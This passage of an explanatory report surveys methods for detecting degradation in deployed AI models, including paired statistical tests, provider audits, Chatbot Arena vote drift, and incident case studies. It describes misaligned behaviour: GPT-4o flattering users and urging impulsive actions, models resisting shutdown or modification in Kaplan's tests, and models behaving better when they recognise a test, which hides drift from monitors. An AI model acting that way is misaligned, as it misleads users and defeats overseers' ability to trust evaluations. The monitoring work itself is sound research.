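An alarm from any of these methods doesn't show what happened. When the Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, Parasail explained that a machine had failed and that it had moved to another hardware supplier. Nothing in the alarm distinguished this from a new model or a compromised one.

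### Has it become worse?

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* that a model's scores on individual questions can change without any loss of overall quality. They ran the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the scores flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changing the chips or the serving software, which in theory doesn't affect the output, flipped up to 2.8%. Overall accuracy never changed by more than 0.14 percentage points.

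Kübler and colleagues wanted to help engineers check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had damaged it. The test they use can also compare last month's version with this month's. It is based on the statistician Quinn McNemar's 1947 observation that when two sets of results come from the same people or questions, only the cases where they disagree help show which is better. The tester gives both versions the same questions and sets aside those that both got right or both got wrong. Let *b* be the number of questions that went from right to wrong, and *c* the number that went from wrong to right. If the new version is no worse, each change is like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting *b* or more heads in *b* + *c* tosses. The test is one-sided, so it raises an alarm only for a decline.

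Two compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter model flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of the scores, so a change detector would show them as about equally altered. But the flips in the first nearly balanced out, and its accuracy was slightly higher than the original's. The second lost 0.79 points of accuracy, and a decline that large would occur by chance only about once in 60,000 tests.

Pairing the scores question by question makes the comparison much more precise. The smallest loss that Kübler and colleagues report detecting is 0.29 points, in a 70-billion-parameter model tested on about 20,000 questions. Roughly 850 scores flipped, about 455 for the worse and 395 for the better. Treating the two accuracy figures as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a standard error of about 0.49 points, too large to detect the loss. Pairing reduces the standard error to 0.14 points.

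That detection was narrow, though. Kübler and colleagues compute three p-values, one for all questions pooled and two that combine the individual benchmarks in different ways, and they report a degradation if any of the three is below 5%. This rule could raise false alarms up to 15% of the time, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. For the 0.29-point loss, the three values were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, a tester would need at least one value below 1.7%, and so would not have reported this loss.

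The coin-toss logic also suggests saving money by dropping questions that never flip, since they add no information. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times with a little randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and 5,604 questions had the same result every time. The remaining questions still captured 86–89% of the flips that two compressed versions produced. The shortened test can no longer measure the model's accuracy, but it can still show whether the model has declined.

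Unsafe behaviour often has no answer key, and a tester may not want an alarm for every trivial shift. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, let the tester choose a tolerance. Both versions reply to the same prompts, and a scoring program rates each reply between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The test then takes the form of a series of bets. A small neural network learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the old version than of the new one. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new prompt that the pattern will continue. The stake is multiplied by

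(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε,

where φ is the network's output and ε is the tolerance. The tolerance acts as a fee on each bet. At ε = 0.0038, a bet has to earn more than 0.38% to break even, and at 0.076 it has to earn 7.9%. If the two versions differ by no more than the tolerance, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can raise an alarm at that point and may look at the results after every prompt.

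Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models in stages. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts, and the more altered ones within a few hundred. When they compared unchanged models with themselves, fewer than 5% of the tests raised an alarm.

Choosing the tolerance requires judgement. Richter and colleagues suggest setting it by measuring how far the scores move under a change that everybody accepts. In one test they changed the sampling settings, and in another they added a few worked examples to the prompt. With the second tolerance, the test nearly always distinguished Llama 3's translations from those of Aya-23-8B, a general-purpose multilingual model, after only 100 samples. Aya's translations scored much higher, so the test detects improvement as well as decline, and the tester has to look at the scores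 to see which occurred. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed for very isolated changes such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, because ordinary prompts may never contain the trigger.

### Calibrating a test for unsafe behaviour

A score for unsafe behaviour is hard to interpret without knowing how large a change the test could have missed. If a model misbehaves in 0.4% of its replies and a later version does so in 0.9%, Kaplan calculates that a tester needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many studies have far fewer independent replies, especially if they repeat the same few questions.

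Kaplan's own test uses questions on which models more often give the wrong kind of answer. Thirty test for self-interest by checking whether the model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't need. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these comes in six wordings. A further 35 are clearly harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another language model classifies each reply as aligned or not, and the score is the percentage classified as aligned.

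He then calibrates the test. The first check is a null test, in which every model answers everything twice. The two sets of answers should differ only by chance, and on self-interest they typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which matches the expected 5%.

For the second check, Kaplan created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. Fine-tuning on correct advice can itself change a model, so he compared each version with the one trained only on correct answers.

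This choice of reference affects the result. The unmodified Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests, the version trained on correct advice 79%, and the version trained on harmful advice 62%. The harmful content therefore accounts for about 16 points of the 25-point drop from the original model. A researcher studying the cause wants the first figure, but someone responsible for a deployed product would presumably want the second, because users experience the whole change.

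Finally, Kaplan pairs each answer with the same model family's answer to the same question and states the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time. For self-interest, this is about 3 points when Qwen reasons before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. For harmful requests, it is 11 to 23 points. Halving these figures requires four times as many questions. A better classifier would hardly help, because the current one contributed only 2–16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' replies.

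A single overall score would have hidden the problem. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the model trained on harmful advice fell by 2.6 points overall, well within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18. Readings of the model's internal activations were sensitive, but a shift in them did not necessarily mean worse behaviour. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the reading for power-seeking, and the harmful content added a further shift only about half as large, yet the model trained on correct advice behaved no worse on self-interest.

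### When reasoning hides the shift

Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and operators can switch this off to save time and money. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned models with reasoning on and off. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of aligned answers on self-interest relative to the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
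|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

A model trained on 75% harmful data looked the same as one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but its score fell 30 points when reasoning was off. The internal readings were consistent with the second result. At 75% harmful data, the power-seeking reading had already moved 71% of the way to its final value.

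A few sentences of reasoning were enough to produce this effect. In a separate run at the 75% dose, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the shift from 21 points to 5, even though the limit cut off most of the reasoning before it was finished. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so the aligned answers don't seem to have been covering for misaligned reasoning. Among other possible explanations, Kaplan suggests that the training examples may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, because they contained no reasoning, and that reasoning may allow the original safety training to take effect again. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text seemed to hide part of the shift, though that result is less certain.

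The reasoning setting is therefore part of a monitor's baseline. The original Qwen gave aligned answers on self-interest 95.6% of the time with reasoning and 82.8% without it. An operator who switched reasoning off would cause a drop of almost 13 points without changing the weights, and a record made with reasoning on could not be used to predict the new rate. Kaplan recommends testing both settings and reporting the difference.

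These results come from the first version of a paper in which Kaplan deliberately induced drift in two small models. He did only one training run for most doses, and he didn't test closed models or real provider updates. He says the most pressing open question is whether reasoning hides drift as completely in larger models. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a model can pass a test in the default setting and fail it in another.

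### Does the judge have to be right?

An AI judge makes mistakes, and it may be less capable than the model it judges. Kaplan argues that these weaknesses matter less for detecting drift than for measuring how good a model is. If the judge is equally biased before and after a change, the bias cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. The judge has to understand the question well enough to rate an answer, but it need not be better than the model.

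The argument holds exactly for a bias that adds the same number of points each time. Other errors shrink the difference without removing it. Kaplan's classifier for medical advice recognised only 77% of known harmful answers and labelled no correct answer as harmful. With error rates like these, a true rise of 10 points in harmful advice would be measured as 7.7 points. The measured change would be in the right direction but too small, which would make the rise harder to detect.

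A more serious problem arises when the update changes something the judge is biased about. If a judge prefers long answers and the new version writes longer ones, its score goes up even though the judge hasn't changed. Kaplan offers the null test as direct evidence that biases cancel, but that test compares two samples from the same model, written in the same style, so it can't show that the judge treats a new style fairly. The argument that biases cancel also fails if the judge changes between the two measurements, which is a reason to compare systems at the same time.

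Kaplan himself names two limits. No judge can detect a change that falls entirely in its blind spot or that no question tests. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whoever the judge is.

Two AI judges rated how much his questions looked like tests, giving an average of 6 on a scale from 1 (a real user) to 7 (a test). He checked whether the model drifted less on the most test-like questions and found essentially no correlation across the 30 self-interest questions. He also counted how often the model mentioned being tested in its reasoning. The rate was highest, at 75%, when he placed 100 harmful medical answers in the conversation before each question, and that condition produced no drift.

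This gives some reassurance about accidental drift, but not much. If nearly all the questions look like tests, there is little variation in which to find a correlation, and Kaplan had no real user questions to compare them with. He also says the check doesn't cover a model that hides drift on purpose. Comparing versions over time adds another problem. If a model recognises tests equally well before and after an update, the comparison may still show a difference. But if the new version recognises tests more often and behaves better when it does, it will appear to have become safer. Kaplan cites research suggesting that this ability grows with model size, so a larger successor could well be better at recognising tests.

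### What the past can't show

All of these tests measure how much a system has changed from an earlier state, but they don't measure whether that state was acceptable. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen complied with 13% of the clearly harmful requests. If it still complied with 13% a year later, the measured drift would be zero.

Whether a test catches slow change depends on how it handles the reference. To monitor live services, Chauvin and colleagues compared the logprobs from one 24-hour window with those from the next and raised an alarm only if S was above 1 and far outside its recent range. A sudden shift of 2 would easily meet the first condition, but the same shift spread evenly over 60 days would change S by only about 0.03 a day. The border-input test keeps its reference fixed, so small changes can add up until the test detects them. The Stability Monitor also keeps its reference until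 it detects a change, but then replaces it with the latest fingerprint. If nobody investigates the alarm, a harmful change becomes part of the baseline. Richter and colleagues' tolerance has a similar weakness if a company checks each release only against the one before.

The most practical problem is that the old version, which serves as the baseline, can become unavailable. When a new version openly replaces an old one, the tester already knows the system has changed and needs to find out whether the new version is worse. The best way is to run both side by side. In Kaplan's experiments, readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points from one server to another, which is as large as the smallest drift his test can detect. He therefore recommends running both versions on the same server, but a customer can't do this once the provider has withdrawn the old one.

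Stored replies are only a partial substitute, because they cover only the questions somebody asked at the time. Kaplan advises keeping every reply so that a better judge can score it later, and he rescored his own when he added a second judge that rates answers on a seven-point scale. But if the old version was never tested with reasoning off, or on a kind of request that users have only recently begun to make, stored replies can't show how it would have behaved. A tester can download the old weights of an open model, such as the Mistral model that Together AI replaced, and run the missing tests, but only the developer can do this with a closed model.

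## How is an AI system compared with its peers?

The closest peer for a deployed model is usually the same model served by another provider. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can have many such peers. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that their platform for measuring and routing AI services listed 29 providers in late 2025, 24 of which offered at least one DeepSeek model. A leading closed model may be available only from its developer and a few resellers, so its peers are mostly rival models that differ from it in many ways.

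### The same model at another provider

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn the comparison between providers into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts to an endpoint and to a reference copy of the published weights, then asks whether both sets of replies could have come from the same model. The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which for each prompt is

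E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

This works like the Stability Monitor's energy distance, except that *k* measures how similar two replies are rather than how far apart. *x* and *x′* come from the reference, and *y* and *y′* from the endpoint. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a *k* that counts the positions where both replies have the same token. Suppose two reference replies match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two endpoint replies, but a reference reply and an endpoint reply match at only 17. The result is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. The tester finds out how large a result chance alone would produce by computing the statistic many times for pairs of samples from the reference.

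The same statistic can be used with either baseline. If the reference replies are the endpoint's own output from last month, the test becomes historical.

In simulations with ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The altered models were either quantised (their weights had lower numerical precision) or watermarked (their word choice carried a hidden statistical signature). These simulations compared tokens, but many commercial endpoints return only text. When Gao and colleagues compared characters instead, the test still detected every 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, but it detected only 32% of watermarked samples and 7% of samples from an 8-bit version, which is barely above the false-alarm rate.

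They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those produced by the weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, since either is a reasonable way to serve the model. Eleven failed: all four from Perplexity, three of Amazon's four, two from Groq, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

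A pass is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Together AI's four endpoints passed every test, even though the company had disclosed that it used quantisation. This would be unsurprising if the quantisation was mild. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the results before publication.) A failure is also hard to interpret. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of coding problems, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Some of the largest distances were between two versions that both failed almost every problem, in different ways.

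*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a test that needs fewer queries and is harder for a dishonest provider to recognise. The tester needs an authentic copy of the model on their own machine, so the test can't be used on closed models. For those, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares a relay, a service that forwards requests to many models, with an endpoint that the tester trusts. This works only as long as the trusted endpoint doesn't change.

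*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also set their own temperatures, cutoffs for unlikely tokens and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. A test against one reference deployment will wrongly flag some of these differences as a different model.

### How much providers differ

The largest reported gaps come from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with the official endpoints. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's endpoint and about 37% through the resellers. Of the 24 resold endpoints checked, 11 failed a test meant to identify the model from its replies. Scores for harmful output were lower than the official figure on some endpoints and almost twice as high on others, so a safety test run through a reseller could underestimate or overestimate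 the official model's harmful output. Zhang and colleagues chose these three services partly for their popularity and don't extend the results to the other 14 they found.

Established providers also differ. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, Brand and Denain (2025) ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers cut answers short, and one endpoint never received the reasoning-effort setting, so it performed the same at all three levels. Newer models fared worse, presumably because providers had less time to fix their serving software. Brand and Denain counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries, so part of the gap reflects overloaded servers. That matters to customers but doesn't show that the model's answers are worse.

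Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, reports a similar problem in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It found widespread differences between its own service and those of other companies, and traced many odd benchmark scores to incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot sells access to Kimi itself, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, published by the makers of a popular serving program, gives it some support. It describes a first attempt to run Kimi K2 on that program as "broken", while Moonshot's endpoint had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error.

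Providers also differ in how stable they are. When Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi K2 in November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while almost every new fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alarm. A tester who used DeepInfra as the only peer would have had a baseline that kept changing.

Leshin and colleagues compare each provider with the pooled replies of all the others to reduce dependence on one peer. They divide the provider's distance from the pool by the median provider's distance, so a ratio of 2 means the provider is twice as far from the rest as is typical. This works well for finding one bad endpoint, but the ratios hardly change if every provider installs the same faulty update.

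### Votes on unchanged models

Comparing different models raises another problem, because whoever judges the answers may change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied this with votes from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

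Chen and colleagues used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions. Some were dated snapshots that a company had promised not to change, and others had published weights. For each vote they fitted

B = α + β × months + e,

where B is 1 for a "both are bad" vote and 0 otherwise, α is a separate constant for each pair of models, and *e* is everything else. The constants absorb how good the two models are, so β shows how verdicts on the same pair changed.

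The share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. But voters who chose a winner did not change their preferences much. In 2024, the stronger model's share of their votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month.

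Of the 18 fixed models with the most data, 17 showed a significant rise in rejections. The average rise was 1.40 points a month, or more than 8 points in half a year, even though none of the companies had announced a change to these versions. A monitor that compared each model with its own past would have classified this rise as degradation.

The same drift hid progress across the platform. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting a win as one point and a tie as half a point. But the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so anyone who followed only that figure would have concluded that the models had not improved.

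### Did the judges change?

The rise in "both are bad" votes could also have come from harder prompts, changes in how the models were served, or a redesigned website. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation, and the table gives the monthly rise that remained.

| Votes included or factors held constant | Rise per month |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 points |
| Prompt language, subject and difficulty held constant | 1.63 points |
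| Only easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 points |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 points |
| Only models with published weights | 2.12 points |
| Only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 points |
| Only changes between one website update and the next | 1.03 points |

Chen and colleagues also found the rise, at 1.90 points a month, when they followed individual voters over time. Voters who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Together these results suggest that people's standards rose as they got used to better AI, and that a change in who was voting can't fully explain the rise.

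The case that harder prompts don't explain the rise is weaker than the table suggests, because the vote log contains no prompt text. Chen and colleagues had only labels, such as "code" or "complex", which explained about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. They calculate that if the missing prompt information were tied to the trend as strongly as the labels were, it would have to explain about 23% of that variation to account for the whole rise. This seems a lot for individual yes-or-no votes, but the data can't rule it out.

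The models may also not have stayed the same. Chen and colleagues checked the answer lengths of 40 models for signs that a provider had changed the system prompt or the length limit, and only eight passed their strict test for stability. The test accounted for longer prompts and different opponents, but other changes in what people asked might explain the failures.

The finding that preferences stayed stable applies mainly to 2024. In the first months of the study, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Early voters may have become worse at telling good answers from bad ones, or some of the stronger models may have declined. The fall may also be partly noise, because only 8% of the votes date from 2023 and those votes involve a small set of early models. The flat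 trend in 2024 is also compatible with a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over seven and a half months.

The votes also come from people who enjoy comparing chatbots, and they end in August 2024, so they can't show how quickly ordinary users' standards rise or whether standards are still rising.

### Removing the drift with other models

If the drift affects all fixed models in roughly the same way, a tester can measure it on some models and subtract it from others. Chen and colleagues call this re-anchoring. For each of the 18 models they did the following:

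1. Take all votes on pairs of fixed models that do not include the model in question.
2. Estimate from these how much more often voters chose "both are bad" in each month than in the first, holding the pair constant.
3. Subtract that month's figure from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
4. Estimate the trend that remains.

The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. In the earlier measurement model's terms, voters' rising standards are a common shock, and re-anchoring is a difference in differences with fixed models as peers. Including the monitored model in the reference group makes its changes look smaller. If a tester averages five systems, including the monitored one, a 10-point fall in that system lowers the average by 2 points and so appears as a fall of only 8 relative to the average.

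A tester can use this method without knowing whether voters became pickier or prompts became harder, because either change would affect the other models too. Like any comparison between models, the method misses a real decline that all the models share.

After the correction, three of the 18 models still showed a significant rise and one showed a significant fall, which would happen if the shock affected some models more than others. The strength of a pair made little difference to the rise in rejections, which was 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest. The type of model may matter more. Rejections rose by 2.12 points a month for pairs of open models, compared with 1.41 for pairs of OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots. These groups were tested in partly different months, so the comparison is rough. But if the difference is real, correcting a commercial snapshot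 with open models alone would make it appear to improve by about 4 points in six months.

### When the peers improve

Live peers can cause the opposite error. Suppose a system solves 60% of its test tasks in both January and July, while its peers' average rises from 55% to 65%. The table also includes a frozen reference that scored 55% in January.

| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored system | 60% | 60% | 0 |
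| Live peers | 55% | 65% | +10 |
| Gap to live peers | +5 | −5 | −10 |
| Frozen reference | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Gap to frozen reference | +5 | +5 | 0 |

The system has gone from 5 points above its peers to 5 points below, so a difference-in-differences estimate would show a 10-point decline, even though the historical baseline correctly shows no change. If the July tasks were also harder and lowered every score by 4 points, the historical baseline would show a false 4-point decline, and the gap to live peers would still be −5. Only the gap to the frozen reference would correctly stay the same.

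Errors of this size are realistic. The average model's rating on Chatbot Arena rose during the study, from 823 in May 2023 to 1067 in August 2024. The scale works like chess ratings, and Chen and colleagues set GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot at 1000. That snapshot would be expected to score about 73% against a model with the May 2023 average rating, but only about 40% against one with the August 2024 average.

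Whether this is an error depends on what the tester wants to know. A company choosing which model to buy should care that its current one has fallen behind, but a safety team alerted to degradation will waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

### Choosing peers

A good peer should face the same tasks as the monitored system, in the same week and under settings that the tester has recorded. Even small differences in settings can cause the same change in tasks to affect the two systems' scores unequally. Epoch AI found that the open model gpt-oss-120b needed more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA-Diamond, but some providers did not allow that many. If next month's tasks need longer answers, scores at those providers will fall for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere. Counting failed requests separately from wrong answers also helps, so that an overloaded server isn't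 mistaken for a less capable model.

If a new system has no past scores to match, the tester has to guess which peers have a similar loading, for example from their pass rates. Knowing which models belong to the same family may also help. Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models and found that those from the same family generally wrote more alike than those of the same size, though this doesn't prove that models from the same family respond alike to a harder test.

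The tester also has to know which version of a peer is running. Chen and colleagues sorted 129 models by hand and excluded 23 whose names could refer to different versions over time, such as "chatgpt-4o-latest". Dated names are safer, but the results on answer length show that they guarantee little about the settings. The low-cost change detectors described in the previous section would be worth running on the peers too.

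A frozen reference doesn't improve over time as peers do, but it has to stay available. On Chatbot Arena, fewer than 3% of the votes came from pairs of models that voters compared over at least six months, because the platform kept retiring old models. GPT-4's first snapshot disappeared from the data in June 2024. A tester who has to replace a reference can run the old and new ones side by side for some weeks to measure the usual gap between them, then use that gap to continue the record.

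Chen and colleagues also suggest keeping old prompts with their answers and asking today's judges to rate them again. Because the prompts and answers stay the same, any change in the ratings must come from the judges. This is a stricter check on the judges than a frozen model, which still has to answer new prompts. But re-rating old prompts can't show whether users' requests have become harder, so a tester who needs to separate the two causes would have to use both methods.

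They also advise against publishing only the adjusted scores. If people now need more from an AI system than they did a year ago, a rise in rejections still reflects how well the system serves them, even if the system hasn't changed.

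## What did each baseline show when deployed AI products got worse?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published detailed accounts of three episodes in which their products got worse and their own tests didn't prevent it. A fourth episode began with an alarm from an outside tracker. Outsiders can check only parts of the companies' accounts, but the dates and numbers in them are enough to work out what each baseline showed, or would have shown if anyone had used it.

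### The sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before release.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared datasets on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. Such scores can serve as a historical baseline, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, so there was no earlier sycophancy score to compare with the new version's.

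OpenAI also ran an A/B test, a comparative design because the old version was in use at the same time. A small number of users tried the new version, and the company looked at their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage. The users seemed to like the new version, and they probably did, since people often enjoy being agreed with.

The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test counted the same ratings, among other measures, so user approval was part of both the model's training and its testing. A fault that raises approval looks like an improvement in such a test, however many users take part.

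The only warning came from expert testers who spend time talking to each new model. Some of them felt the updated model's behaviour was slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

User feedback and internal signals made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A short A/B test has the same weakness, because it ends before users can tire of the flattery or be harmed by it.

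A comparison with rival models would have helped only if somebody had measured sycophancy, and OpenAI could have used that measure to compare the new version with the old one instead. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It has also committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good, and to announcing small updates. It had not proactively announced this one, so outside testers had no particular reason to compare the model's behaviour that week with the week before.

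### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the software and servers that run the models, whose weights had not changed.

| Fault | Models | Anthropic's own service | Amazon's and Google's platforms |
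|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs (from 5 August) | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Peak of 0.18% at Amazon, under 0.0004% at Google |
| A wrong setting produced stray characters, such as Thai words in English answers (from 25 August) | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Affected | Not affected |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely next token (from late August) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Affected | Not affected |

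Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. They missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The decline was harder to distinguish from noise because only a small share of requests was faulty. Suppose Claude normally solves 90% of test tasks and fails every task that reaches a wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the success rate falls by only 0.7 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a 5% false-alarm rate, a historical test would need about 22,000 tasks before the change and another 22,000 after it. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, about 80 tasks before and 80 after would have been enough. But the test works only if its requests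 go through the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic's remedies include more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on its production systems.

Averages across all servers also mostly hid how unevenly the fault affected users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user's later messages were likely to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore had a bad assistant for a whole session while others noticed nothing. Comparing groups of servers could have shown this difference.

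The best peers were the same models on Amazon's and Google's platforms. Two of the faults didn't occur there at all, and at its worst the routing fault was almost 90 times as common on Anthropic's own service as at Amazon. A gap like that would have pointed to the serving software, but these figures date from after the investigation. At the time, Anthropic saw different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random, inconsistent degradation. Comparisons with peers are harder to interpret when several faults overlap.

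Anthropic's first explanation was also incomplete. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quoted an early notice in which Anthropic blamed a software rollout that had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. Anthropic's postmortem also described a routing fault that had started almost three weeks before the rollout and wasn't fixed on every platform until 18 September.

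### MarginLab's alarm, January 2026

Anthropic's postmortem prompted an outside group called MarginLab to start testing Claude Code every day. *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, by qwesr123, quotes MarginLab describing itself as independent of the model developers. The test uses selected tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a software engineering benchmark. MarginLab always runs the newest release of Claude Code with the best available Claude model, so its results cover the whole product, including the harness.

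In late January 2026, qwesr123 wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the past month. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. He didn't say how much the fault had affected performance.

This fault can't plausibly account for the whole decline. To lower a 30-day average by 4 points, a three-day fault would have to lower the score by 40 points each day. Commenters quoted a baseline pass rate of 58%, so Claude Code would have had to solve only about 18% of its tasks on those days. If the fault affected only two daily runs, the score would have had to fall by 60 points in each, which is more than the baseline. A more believable drop of 10 points for three days would have lowered the monthly average by 1 point.

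The remaining 3 points might come from other harness updates during the month, a real change in the served model, or chance. In a copy of the discussion on frontpage, a co-author of SWE-bench, an older benchmark of the same kind, said that MarginLab seemed to run only 50 tasks, once a day, and that this alone could explain much of the movement. The next table shows how far the score has to move to leave the 95% range around a pass rate of 58%. The daily figure agrees with the tracker's displayed threshold of 14 points.

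| Period | Test runs | Change needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 14 points |
| One week | 350 | 5.2 points |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 2.5 points |

A true 10-point fall would set off the daily alarm only about 30% of the time. MarginLab conceded its daily ranges were too wide to be very useful and said the weekly figures were more sensitive.

A fall of 4 points exceeds the monthly threshold of 2.5, but one critic objected that the baseline is itself an estimate and that the test should allow for the uncertainty in both figures. If the baseline also came from 1,500 runs, the threshold would be about 3.5 points, and chance alone would produce a change of 4 points or more about 2.7% of the time. MarginLab also reported significant differences over any of the three periods, which created three opportunities for a false alarm. A tester who corrected for this by requiring a p-value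 below 1.7% would not have reported the decline.

But these calculations treat each run as having an independent 58% chance of success. If MarginLab used the same 50 tasks each day, and Claude Code nearly always passed some and nearly always failed others, there was less noise than calculated and the evidence for a decline was stronger. It would then be less clear whether the decline extended to other tasks.

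The SWE-bench co-author recommended 300 tasks, run five to ten times a day. Five such rounds would give 1,500 runs, so the tracker could detect in one day what now takes it a month. MarginLab estimated that 50 runs would cost $100–150 at Anthropic's normal prices, which puts the larger test at $3,000–4,500 a day. (MarginLab itself was using a subscription that cost $200 a month.)

MarginLab also tracked Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and a commenter noted that it was doing better. This is some evidence against a common cause, such as a problem with the testing machines, but it doesn't show that Claude Code had declined relative to Codex. If both trackers had the same number of runs and equally uncertain baselines, the difference between their monthly changes would have a margin of error of about 5 points. If Codex's score hadn't changed, the gap would be 4 points, which is within that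 margin.

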